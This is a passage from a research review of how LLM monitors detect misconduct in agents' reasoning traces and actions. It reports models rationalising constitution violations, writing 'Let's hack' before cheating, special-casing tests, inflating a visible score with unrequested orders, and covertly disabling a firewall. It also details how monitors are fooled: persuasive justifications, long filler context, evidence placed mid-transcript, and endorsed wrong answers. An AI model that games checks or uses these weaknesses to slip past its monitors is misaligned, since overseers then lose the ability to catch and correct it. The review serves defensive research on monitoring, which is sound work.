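A rise in these counts doesn't necessarily mean that the justifications became more persuasive, because the model also broke the constitution more often as training went on. Suppose it does so in 10 of 60 answers early in training and 50 of 60 later, and the justifications persuade the monitor to dismiss a fifth of these violations at both points. The count would still rise from 2 to 10.

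Howe and Carroll also don't report flips in the other direction, where the monitor passes a violation on the answer alone and flags it after reading the trace. Without a count of these, we can't tell whether the trace helped or hurt overall. Some flips may also be noise, since a monitor whose verdicts vary slightly between readings would produce flips in both directions even if the trace made no difference.

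The experiment is also limited because it used small models and trained each only once per setting, so another run might give different counts. The tasks were easy enough to do without written reasoning. A model can recommend a katana without first working through the choice in writing, so it can use the trace to argue for that choice. On a task that needs written reasoning, much of the trace has to consist of steps toward the answer, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model could slant those steps as easily. Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading developer would train only on data that contradict its constitution. They ask whether a dataset with 5% of such data would cause the problem in 5% of cases, or whether the model would ignore those data.

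### When reading the reasoning helps

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, ran a similar comparison and counted flips in both directions. Ten judges decided whether answers were correct, so a miss here is a wrong answer that the judge accepts and involves no misconduct. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote the answers and the reasoning. It answered 23% of one set of factual questions correctly. The table shows results for three of the judges, with the published rates converted into shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers.

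| Judge | Wrong answers passed: answer only | With reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

With the reasoning, Qwen3-8B wrongly changed its verdict from "incorrect" to "correct" in 34% of all cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 0.6%, and it rightly changed its verdict from "correct" to "incorrect" in 16.6%. But it also began to reject many right answers. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 84% because most answers in this set were wrong, while its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.74. The reasoning made Claude more likely to reject answers but, as measured by balanced accuracy, no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

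When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, every judge, including the stronger ones, passed more of them after reading the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible even when the answer is wrong. The judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, and might have done better with time to check.

In 2025 OpenAI found its monitor far more effective at detecting misconduct when it could read an agent's trace as well as its actions. The agents often wrote things like "Let's hack" before they cheated. OpenAI points out that a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code may be very hard to find from the code alone, but much easier if the agent mentions it in the trace. However, a trace that defends the misconduct may make it harder for the monitor to detect.

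### How a justification gets too much weight

We can describe persuasion as a mistake about the weight of evidence. Suppose a monitor has seen only the answer and considers a violation four times as likely as compliance. The odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Then it reads a justification in the trace. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(justification | violation) / P(justification | compliance).

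If the monitor assumes that compliant models write such justifications ten times as often as violators do, it divides the 4 to 1 odds of a violation by ten. The odds fall to 0.4 to 1, a probability of 29%, so with a 50% threshold it raises no alarm. But if violators write such justifications just as often as compliant models, the odds should stay at 4 to 1.

The monitor's estimate may once have been correct. Suppose that of 100 suspicious-looking answers, 80 are violations and 20 are harmless, and that half of the harmless ones come with a justification.

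| Share of violations with a justification | Violations with one | Harmless answers with one | Odds of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 10 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 4 to 1 |
| 100% | 80 | 10 | 8 to 1 |

In the first row, a monitor that accepts justifications misses 4 violations and avoids 10 false alarms, which may be a good trade. Training can then move the model to the second row, as it seems to have done with Howe and Carroll's model. There, the same monitor misses 40 violations and still avoids 10 false alarms. In the last row, a justification should make the monitor more suspicious.

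A justification fails to persuade a monitor when the answer alone is strong enough evidence of a violation. If the answer suggests a violation at odds of 20 to 1, a justification that cuts those odds tenfold leaves them at 2 to 1, and the monitor still raises an alarm. Justifications are therefore most dangerous when the answer or action is ambiguous, as in the security incident, where the same commands would have been acceptable in a simulated network.

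Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's counts may be low because it gives justifications less weight than the small monitor does, or only because it is more confident in its verdict on the answer. In that second case, justifications could still persuade it in harder cases. Counting flips can't separate these explanations, but comparing suspicion scores before and after the monitor reads the trace would show how much each justification changed the score.

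Judges seem to be persuaded partly by how smoothly the reasoning reads. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. With Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o as judges, the share of answers passed fell from 91% to 61% and from 49% to 18%, respectively. Drops of about 30 points suggest that much of the earlier approval depended on fluency, although a judge might reasonably distrust a model that wanders off the subject.

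Monitors can also generate their own excuses for an agent's behavior. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a bookkeeping task in which an agent must reconcile a fixed set of orders. The agent sees a score, which is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete, and can raise it by adding orders nobody asked for and completing those. With two of four required orders done, the score is 50%. Adding and completing two extra orders raises it to four out of six, or 67%.

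Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, acting as monitor, read the full log of actions in 30 scripted episodes of this kind. The prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without real progress. Gemini usually described the extra orders correctly, but it flagged none of the episodes. In one case it wrote that the agent had not manipulated the score to hide the unfinished orders. Gemini had no reasoning trace to read, so no written justification can have persuaded it. A monitor that discounted every justification in a trace could still make this mistake.

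### Sound defences and honest doubts

Some justifications are correct. In the working-days example, the user might have written that the function is a placeholder for a demonstration and will only receive those two dates. The assistant could cite this remark in paragraph 137, and returning 7 for those dates would be legitimate. Models that believe they are in a simulation are also often right, because developers run many security tests in simulated networks.

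A monitor that ignores all justifications will flag these cases. In the example with 100 suspicious answers, it catches all 80 violations and raises 20 false alarms, 10 of them on answers that the model defended. To do better, a monitor has to check the justification against something the model didn't write, such as the user's message, the test file or the network address. In the katana case, rereading the principle of helpfulness would have been enough. In the security incident, the monitor would have needed evidence about whether the network was real.

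Monitors also raise false alarms on models that consider a bad option and reject it. Yang and colleagues document several such cases in experiments with misleading hints. In one, a tag in the prompt gave C as the answer, but the model wrote that it was confused, suspected the tag was wrong and stayed with B, the answer its own analysis supported. The monitor flagged it for relying on the tag. In another, the model expressed many doubts while working through a chemistry question and also chose B over a planted C. The monitor called this circular thinking and flagged it. In a third, the monitor, GPT-4o mini, flagged the model because its answer differed from the planted one, which the monitor had mistaken for an answer key.

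A model that follows a hint and one that rejects it may use nearly the same words, because both mention the hint and discuss whether to trust it. Yang and colleagues think their monitors focused on this local wording and overlooked the model's final choice. In multiple-choice questions, it is easy to check whether the model could have followed the hint, since a model that answers B can't have followed a hint towards C. With agents, it may be harder to tell whether the model has dropped the idea, and some developers, including Anthropic, want to hear about cases even where it more clearly has.

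It is hard to tell how common these false alarms are. Yang and colleagues' figure of 54.7% for Qwen3-14B is the share of all answers that the monitor flagged multiplied by the share in which the model kept its original answer. This product equals the share of answers wrongly flagged only if the monitor flags answers that resist the hint as often as those that follow it. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers follow the hint, and that the monitor flags all 20 as well as 40 of the other 80. The product is 60% × 80% = 48%, but the monitor has wrongly flagged only 40% of the answers. The true figure for Qwen3-14B is therefore probably lower than 54.7%, though it could still be high.

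Anwar and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate on mathematics problems where a model could exploit the reward by giving negative answers. A monitor based on Llama 3.1 8B, using a prompt taken from a different monitor, flagged 53.1% of the harmless traces, most of which contained ordinary mathematical reasoning. The rate fell to 13.4% with a new prompt that listed specific signs, such as a statement that the model is choosing a negative value because of the evaluator. The new prompt reduces false alarms on ordinary reasoning, but it can miss motivated reasoning, because a model that gives a mathematical pretext for its negative answer shows none of these signs.

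Kezendirane found the same trade-off with a small monitor that had to tell cheating from honest failure. With one prompt, a monitor based on Llama 3.1 8B caught 13 of 14 episodes in which the agent had tried to manipulate its score, but it also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With another prompt, it caught only 4 of the 14 but flagged none of the honest failures. The AUC was 0.70 with the first prompt and 0.64 with the second, so changing the prompt acted mostly like moving the threshold and did little to help the monitor tell the two groups apart.

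Training the monitor may help more. Yang and colleagues collected pairs of reports on the same trace, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong one, and trained a small Qwen3 monitor to prefer the right one. It did better than their other monitors on six of eight kinds of hint, on a score combining escapes and false alarms. But the training data covered the same eight kinds of hint as the test, so the result doesn't show that the monitor would recognise honest deliberation about anything else. The score also uses the product of averages described above.

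### Signals from inside the model

If written justifications can mislead a monitor, evidence from outside the text may help. One source is the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the model's behaviour from these numbers. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to detect motivated reasoning in three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

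The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already filled in under the model's name, or a tag in the prompt. They labelled a case as motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer, and as aligned if it would have chosen that answer anyway. To label individual cases, they turned off random sampling so that each prompt produced only one answer.

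The probes separated motivated cases from all others before the model had written anything, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 depending on the model, the questions and the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin also compared the probes with a GPT-5-nano monitor that read the whole trace and knew how the hint had been planted. This comparison tested how well each separated motivated cases from aligned ones, where the final answer is the same. The early probes did about as well as the monitor. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better, though by a smaller margin for Llama 3.1 8B.

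Another probe predicted which answer the hint had favoured. For Qwen3-8B on one set of questions, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. The model may use the hint again as it reaches an answer, even when its trace never mentions the hint.

These results provide little evidence about monitors persuaded by a written defence. For two of the three kinds of hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin removed all traces containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", because they wanted to test cases in which the trace doesn't acknowledge the hint. A monitor has the least evidence in those cases. Howe and Carroll's model, by contrast, discussed the rule it was breaking. A probe might also detect that kind of motivated reasoning, but Mirtaheri and Belkin didn't test this.

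Probes also have practical limits. These were trained on thousands of questions with known hints and tested on the same kinds of hint. A developer who wants to catch a new kind of misconduct may have no labelled examples to train on. A company that uses another developer's model over the internet usually can't see the model's activations.

The early probes are also not accurate enough to replace a monitor. If their scores for motivated and unmotivated cases are normally distributed with equal variance, a probe with an AUC of 0.82 misses about 85% of motivated cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one with an AUC of 0.65 misses about 96%.

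A weak probe can still be useful alongside a monitor. On the same assumption, a probe with an AUC of 0.8 that flags 20% of harmless cases catches about 64% of the bad ones, so it is about 3.2 times as likely to flag a bad case as a harmless one. In the odds example, the justification lowered the monitor's odds from 4 to 1 to 0.4 to 1. An alarm from the probe would raise them to about 1.3 to 1, just above the threshold. This works only if the probe's errors are unrelated to the quality of the written justification. The factor of 3.2 also has to come from labelled cases, and it can go out of date when the developer trains the model further.

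## Monitors that check the conclusion instead of the reasoning

A monitor can pass bad reasoning because the conclusion looks right, even when the trace contains no justification for that reasoning. When asked whether the reasoning is sound, the monitor instead checks whether the answer is acceptable, which is usually easier. In the working-days example, it would confirm that the function returns 7 for the tested period and overlook how the assistant got that number.

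A monitor that checks only the conclusion can still catch bad reasoning that produces a bad result, but it misses bad reasoning that ends in an acceptable output. For example, an agent that special-cases its tests will still pass them, and sabotaged code can run without errors.

Researchers have long distinguished wrong answers from faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) measured errors in the final answer separately from errors in the steps. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) applies a catalogue of biases to 15 language models that act as judges. The catalogue lists checking the conclusion instead of the reasoning as "fallacy oversight".

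Even without a reference answer, a monitor can judge an argument by how plausible the conclusion seems instead of checking the reasoning. For example, "all birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is a valid argument with a false conclusion, so logic and intuition conflict. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), 12 of 14 models judged syllogisms more accurately when the two agreed. Llama 3.2 3B was right in 82% of those cases and 35% of the conflicting ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 100% and 98.6%.

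### Physics errors that nobody planted

To test monitors for this shortcut, researchers need flawed traces with correct answers. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for them among solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard problems. They kept 79 text-only questions that had one exact answer and required several steps of reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, which gave 237 traces. The errors in these traces were the models' own, not planted by the researchers.

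Each trace was labeled with whether its final answer was correct and which step first contained a false claim. A false claim counted even if the model later corrected it or never used it. Trying an approach and dropping it did not count unless the model claimed something false along the way.

Physicists labelled 174 of the traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all 237 in a structured debate. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. On the traces both sides labelled, they agreed about the final answer in 95.6% of cases and about whether there was an error in 79.3%. When both named a false step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choice. The labels for final answers are therefore much more reliable than those for the exact location of an error.

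| Final answer | Reasoning | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No error | 130 |
| Correct | Error | 24 |
| Wrong | Error | 83 |

### What a trusted answer adds

Eight models then acted as monitors. Each read the problem and the whole trace, decided whether there was an error and named the first false step. In the answer-blind condition, the monitors had no reference answer. In another, they saw the correct answer with a note that nobody had verified it. In a third, they saw the answer certified as correct, with a warning that a trace can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

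Mean balanced accuracy was 0.637 for answer-blind monitors, 0.712 for monitors given the unverified answer, and 0.796 for monitors given the certified one. Compared with answer-blind monitoring, the certified answer raised the detection rate from 62% to 84% and the share of error-free traces correctly passed from 66% to 76%.

However, a monitor could do even better without reading any reasoning. Suppose it flags a trace exactly when the final answer differs from the certified one. It catches 83 of the 107 flawed traces and raises no false alarms, so its balanced accuracy is

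(83/107 + 1) / 2 = 0.888.

This monitor misses all 24 flawed traces with correct answers, so a score of 0.796 does not prove that a monitor can check an argument.

The certified answer helped almost only on traces with wrong answers, where it raised the mean detection rate by 29.9 percentage points, from about 65% to about 95%. Qwen3-32B did little better than chance without the answer, but with it flagged 96% of these traces, nearly as many as Anthropic's Fable 5.

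On the 24 flawed traces with correct answers, the mean detection rate fell from about 52% to about 44%, a change of −8.3 points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0). The decline may be due to chance, but an improvement anywhere near 30 points is very unlikely.

Yeadon and colleagues also had monitors judge each trace without the answer, then showed them the certified answer and let them revise their verdict. The monitors then flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the flawed traces with correct answers. They also withdrew some correct flags on that second group. The researchers put the effect of seeing the answer at 19 points, after subtracting the withdrawals that occurred when monitors reconsidered without it.

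Twenty-four traces are a small sample, and the lead author had to settle the labels of 16 of them. Other experiments offer some support. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) had ten models write deliberately flawed explanations and then judge them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.79 at recognising the flaws when the answer was wrong and 0.58 when it was right. The models differed widely. GPT-5 scored 0.59 and −0.05 respectively, while GPT-4o did slightly better when the answer was right. A low score can also mean that the model failed to write a flawed explanation.

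*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) tested models that score each step of a mathematical solution. On flawed solutions with correct answers, nine existing models located on average between 4% and 38% of the errors. This is weak evidence that they checked the answer instead of the reasoning, because most of them were almost as bad at finding errors in general. On one set of olympiad-level problems, Skywork-PRM-7B located 13% of the errors in solutions with correct answers and 14% of those in all flawed solutions. A clearer sign of the shortcut is that four of the models gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

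### Changing only the answer

Flawed traces with wrong answers may differ from those with correct answers in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept the trace the same and changed only the supposedly certified answer. They ran this experiment on seven of the eight monitors.

Suppose a flawed trace concludes that the answer is 12 when the correct answer is 15. The monitor reads the trace twice, once with 15 certified as correct and once with 12. Across 82 traces with wrong answers, certifying the trace's answer instead of the correct one reduced flagging by 65.9 points (95% interval 60.2 to 71.1). Flagging was also 38.9 points lower than when the monitors had no reference answer, so certifying the wrong answer did more than remove the benefit of having the correct one.

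Endorsing the wrong conclusion also made monitors miss errors they were able to find. In 177 cases, a monitor that hadn't been shown an answer had named the exact step containing the error. The same monitors passed 98 of these traces (55%) when the prompt endorsed the wrong conclusion, but only 2 when they saw the true answer. Each case is one monitor reading one trace, so several cases can involve the same error. The monitors couldn't see their earlier verdicts, so in the 98 cases they failed to repeat a diagnosis rather than retracting it. The true-answer result slightly overstates how well monitors find errors, because they can flag a trace just for disagreeing with that answer.

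Even strong monitors flagged far fewer of these traces when the prompt endorsed the wrong conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% when answer-blind to 27%, and Fable 5's fell from 83% to 19%.

The researchers also did the reverse with 50 error-free traces, certifying a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 58.0 points (45.1 to 69.9). In 165 of the 199 new flags, or 82.9%, the monitor identified a step inside the derivation as the error instead of the conclusion. Unless the labellers overlooked errors in these traces, the monitors were flagging sound steps. Such an alarm could easily mislead a human reviewer, because a specific step and a stated reason suggest that the monitor has checked the argument.

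Access to the facts does not always prevent this. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could use tools to inspect the result of a database migration. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but still failed the run because it deferred to a false assessment in the prompt, attributed to an expert. Without that assessment, it passed the same migration with a score of 0.99. This is a single example, but agents do this kind of task at work.

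### Raising an alarm and finding the error

A monitor that flags a flawed trace for the wrong reason still counts as having detected it. Localisation is a stricter test, because the monitor must also name the right step. If the monitor names the wrong step, a reviewer who checks that step and finds nothing wrong may dismiss a justified alarm.

The table shows where the eight monitors placed their flags on the 107 flawed traces in the Yeadon experiment.

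| Outcome | Answer-blind | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| No step flagged | 38% | 17% |
| Flag before the first error | 15% | 11% |
| Flag on the first error | 26% | 38% |
| Flag after the first error | 21% | 35% |

When given the certified answer, monitors missed far fewer traces, but many of the new flags came too late in the trace. The monitors may have worked backwards from the wrong conclusion and stopped at the first problem they found, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

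Some of the improvement in localisation is due to chance, because a monitor that flags more traces will hit the right step by chance more often. On a scale where 0 is random placement and 1 is perfect, localisation still rose from 0.20 to 0.31. Uncertain labels also lower the scores. On the 19 traces where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all agreed on the step, exact localisation rose from 38% to 63%. So a trusted answer helps monitors find errors, provided the error shows in the conclusion.

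In tasks without long derivations, too, a judge can detect that an answer is faulty without identifying what is wrong with it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer relies on an outdated document. In a pilot where Gemini saw only the citation, it reported some problem in all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason in only 11.

### Right answers from invalid arguments

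Most of the errors in the 24 flawed traces with correct answers were harmless. Eight occurred in an approach the model abandoned or a passage it later repaired. Seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation mistakes that left the result unchanged. In one of these, a wrong factor of plus or minus one appeared twice and cancelled out.

Only two traces reached the correct answer without a valid argument for it. One question asked whether putting a mute on a violin's bridge makes a certain resonance frequency go up or down. The model answered "down" on the grounds that the amplitude of the vibration decreases, but the frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

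The other question was how many eigenvalues of an equation from a theory with extra dimensions of space lie below 14. The model wrote that every eigenvalue except zero occurs exactly twice. It counted zero and one pair, and answered 3. The pair is actually two different eigenvalues, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so 3 is correct.

A small change to the question exposes the mistake. If the limit were 11.82 instead of 14, only zero and 11.79 would lie below it, and the correct answer would be 2. The model's argument could never give 2, because it counts zero plus some number of pairs, which is always odd. A monitor that only compares the answer 3 with a certified 3 would miss the false claim. In the working-days example, shifting the period by a day exposes the assistant's special case in the same way.

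The other 22 errors were harmless, which weakens the result on correct-answer traces. A company is unlikely to want an alarm for every slip that a model corrects two steps later, so a monitor that lets one through breaks the labelling rule but endangers no one. This objection applies less to the experiment with swapped answers, because it used flawed traces that had originally ended in wrong answers.

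Two traces out of 237 is less than 1%, but the share depends heavily on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that invalid reasoning very rarely led to correct answers on a set of 500 mathematics problems, which have many possible answers, so a guess is unlikely to be right. Correct answers from invalid reasoning were common when models had to choose the better of two responses, where a guess is right half the time.

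Software security is closer to the second case, because a model often only has to classify code as vulnerable or not. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. In the paper's main example, a program uses a block of memory after releasing it. The model correctly classified the program as vulnerable but blamed the wrong line, because it relied on an outdated comment in the code. A language model acting as judge also relied on the comment and accepted the explanation.

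Hu and colleagues propose that the model record each memory operation and assumption in a structured form, most of which a program can check against the code. They say their system exposes 87% of the reasoning errors that judges of free-form text miss. The method depends on a task with clearly defined steps, and such a form would be harder to write for an agent's general office work.

### When it makes sense to trust the answer

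A trusted answer is good evidence for a monitor to use. In the physics data, 45% of all traces contain an error (107 of 237), but only 16% of traces with correct answers do (24 of 154). A monitor should therefore assign a much lower probability of error when the answer is known to be correct. Yeadon and colleagues accept this, and object only to treating the resulting score as a measure of how well the monitor checks reasoning.

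An acceptable answer, like a written justification, is not evidence of honest work if misconduct produces it just as often. If honest and cheating programs all pass the visible tests, a monitor that treats passing as a sign of honest work will miss cheating that it might have caught without the test results.

Trusted answers can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found incorrect or physically defective reference answers for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely. They corrected the ones they kept before running the monitors. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and about 20% of the step labels in PRM800K, a mathematics dataset. When a model makes the same mistake as the answer key, the monitor is in the same position as those whose prompts endorsed a wrong conclusion, although nobody meant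 to deceive it.

A full worked solution can help more than a bare answer, because the monitor can compare the steps. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader without a reference solution or marking scheme scored weak proofs an average of 1.7 points too high, on a scale up to 7. In most of the largest disagreements between graders with and without this material, the proof was well presented but contained a fundamental logical error. But an agent's work often has no worked solution to compare it with.

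None of the physics errors involved misconduct, and no model was trying to get past a monitor. A subtle mistake about eigenvalues may be harder to notice than a plain statement that a function will return 7 for two particular dates. A company therefore can't use the miss rates to estimate how much misconduct its monitor would overlook. But it can test its monitor with the same method, by keeping a trace fixed, changing only the reported test result or reference answer, and seeing whether the verdict changes. Yeadon and colleagues recommend this check, along with an answer-blind condition, separate results for traces whose conclusion reveals the error, and a measure of localisation.

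### Which steps decide the answer

To ignore harmless errors and catch serious ones, a monitor has to judge which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared such judgements with measurements of how much each step changed a model's answer. They collected 1,800 responses to mathematics problems from each of three small Qwen3 models. They cut each response off after every step, let the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is then

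share reaching the answer after the step − share reaching it before the step.

One trace contains two sentences that look much alike, each about a possible mistake. The first, about a possible error in the problem setup, changed nothing. The later one, about whether point A was placed wrongly, led to a sign error and raised the share from about 52% to about 94%, so the importance of the step was 0.42.

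Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it very probably changed the share by more than 10 points. Only 1.8% of steps met this standard in the main test set, and 2.3% in a second one. Language models then rated the importance of each step, given the question, the correct answer and the full response. The best model scored about 0.07 on a measure of how well its ratings picked out the consequential steps, where chance gives about 0.02. Measuring the same steps a second time gives about 0.6, a practical upper limit.

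Models that the researchers trained for the task did better, but mainly on responses with wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential when the answer was wrong and only 8% to 16% when it was right. Part of this gap may arise because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to guess.

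In some traces, no step matters. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the traces contained a step that mattered. When the prompt mentioned an expert's opinion, the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time, and only 15% of the traces contained such a step. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) also found that models often settle on an answer well before the trace ends, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged.

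A step with no measured importance can still be a necessary part of the argument. If the model would almost certainly have calculated a sum anyway, writing it down doesn't change the probability of the answer, although a wrong sum might. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), editing a written step changed the answer in 88% of 873 cases on tasks that chain several steps. A monitor also doesn't always need to know how important a step is. Paragraph 137 is incriminating even if the assistant was already certain to return 7.

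People also find it hard to tell which steps influence a model. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change a later one. They were right 29% of the time, and guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The correct choice was sometimes a sentence with almost no content. In one example about a runner's weekly distance, the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and one of the wrong choices was the sentence giving the number and length of the sprints.

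## How detection changes with the length of the text and the place of the evidence

Paragraph 137 is one of 200 paragraphs in the working-days trace. A monitor that catches it there might overlook it in a trace of 20,000 paragraphs. Researchers usually measure length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, and the working-days trace might contain 20,000 tokens. The longest records that researchers have tested contain more than 800,000 tokens, about as much text as six or seven novels.

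### What changes when a trace gets longer

When a study finds more misses in longer traces, one or more of three effects may be responsible. Longer traces usually contain more text unrelated to the misconduct. The incriminating passage may also be further from the end, where the monitor gives its verdict. And long traces tend to come from hard tasks, whose reasoning is difficult to follow at any length.

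The remedy depends on the cause. If irrelevant text is the problem, a developer can give the monitor less to read. If distance is the problem, the monitor can give verdicts more often. If the task is too hard for the monitor, neither change will help much.

The table shows what varies in the most common study designs.

| Design | Amount of irrelevant text | Distance from evidence to verdict | Difficulty of the task |
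|---|---|---|---|
| Group natural traces by length | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Add harmless text before the evidence | Varies | Fixed | Fixed |
| Add harmless text on both sides | Varies | Varies | Fixed |
| Move the evidence within a text of fixed length | Fixed | Varies | Fixed |
| Swap the surrounding text for other text of the same length | Only the kind of text varies | Fixed | Fixed |

Adding text before the evidence doesn't fully isolate the effect of length. Many prompts put the monitor's instructions at the top, so the added text also moves the evidence further from the instructions.

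### Harmless work before and after a dangerous action

*Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) reports the largest effects. It tested Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors of coding agents. Each monitor read a transcript of an agent's work and answered yes or no on whether it contained a harmful action. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000.

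In one experiment, Martin and Roger put transcripts of ordinary coding work in front of transcripts in which an agent covertly disabled a firewall. After 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, the monitors missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often as when they read the original transcripts alone.

Martin and Roger call their source MonitorBench, which is also the name of a benchmark for reasoning traces. The firewall suggests that they used a different dataset, MonitoringBench. *Back to Basics* (2026) lists tampering with a firewall policy as one of that dataset's four covert tasks. Kucukkurt and Elasky (2026) also say in *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* that Anthropic has used the dataset, and Martin and Roger did their research there as part of a fellowship programme. MonitoringBench consists of records of what agents did, such as the commands they ran and the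 results. Its creators deleted all of the agent's reasoning from the hardest part. The result is therefore probably evidence of how length affects the detection of bad actions, and only indirect evidence of how it affects the detection of bad reasoning.

The ratios don't show how many extra misses the added text causes. A monitor whose miss rate rises from 1% to 30% misses 30 times as often, while one whose rate rises from 30% to 60% misses only twice as often, but both miss about 30 more bad transcripts in every hundred.

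It is also unclear whether the monitors became worse at telling bad transcripts from harmless ones, or just less likely to flag any long transcript. Martin and Roger adjusted the prompts until each monitor flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts, but they did not measure the false-alarm rate precisely. If scores are normally distributed and the averages for bad and harmless transcripts are 3 standard deviations apart, a monitor misses 17% of bad transcripts at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 54% at a rate of 0.1%. Misses would triple even though the separation between the two groups stayed the same. A developer could reverse that change with a lower threshold or a stricter prompt, but would need a better way of reading transcripts to recover lost separation.

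Martin and Roger then added text on both sides of the firewall transcripts. With 500,000 tokens before and 100,000 after, the detection rate fell to 5% for a monitor that answered without thinking first. The rate for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also fell, but by much less.

To test position on its own, the researchers placed an openly harmful command at different points in a real coding transcript. The monitors caught it least often in the middle, far from both the instructions at the top and the verdict at the end, and this weakness was again greater without thinking. The length and the command stayed the same, so the difference must come from the position or from the text right next to the command.

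The monitors could recognise the harmful command when the transcript ended right after it. They could therefore interpret the command, and the surrounding text made them miss it. Giving a monitor only the task and paragraph 137 is the same kind of check.

### What helped in long transcripts

More thinking usually raised the detection rate, with two exceptions. Opus 4.6 did not use a larger thinking budget when given one, and GPT-5.4 did not benefit from a larger budget on the firewall transcripts with text in front.

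After each of the agent's tool calls, Martin and Roger also inserted a reminder to the monitor to look for harmful actions. This helped with the obvious commands but not with the subtler firewall cases placed between two blocks of 300,000 tokens. A reminder may bring the instructions closer to the evidence, but it contains no information about why an inconspicuous firewall change is dangerous.

Running the monitor at several points in the transcript helped too, because some of these checks came soon after the harmful action.

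The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 65,000-token transcripts with harmful one-line commands inserted. It became much better at finding very similar commands, but its improvement on the firewall transcripts was not statistically significant. They also trained it to check made-up company logs, such as records of approved spending, against a written policy. This training helped slightly with the one-line commands but made the monitor worse on the firewall transcripts. Training a monitor to find one kind of evidence in long texts evidently doesn't easily improve its detection of another.

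### Irrelevant text and competing text

The kind of harmless text may matter more than the amount. A language model decides how much weight to give each earlier token through a mechanism called attention. Each token gets a relevance score. If the evidence has the score s and the other tokens have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the evidence receives the share

eˢ / (eˢ + eˢ¹ + eˢ² + …).

Suppose the evidence has a score of 12 and every irrelevant token a score of 0. With 32,000 irrelevant tokens, the evidence receives 84% of the attention. With 800,000, it receives 17%. Five competing tokens that also score 12 reduce the share to 17% even if there is no other text. These scores are invented, and a real model computes attention many times in parallel, but the example shows how a few similar statements can draw as much attention away from the evidence as a very long irrelevant text.

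Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested five small open models with up to 3 billion parameters. Each model had to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text. Liu kept the length of the text and the position of the statement fixed and changed only the surrounding text.

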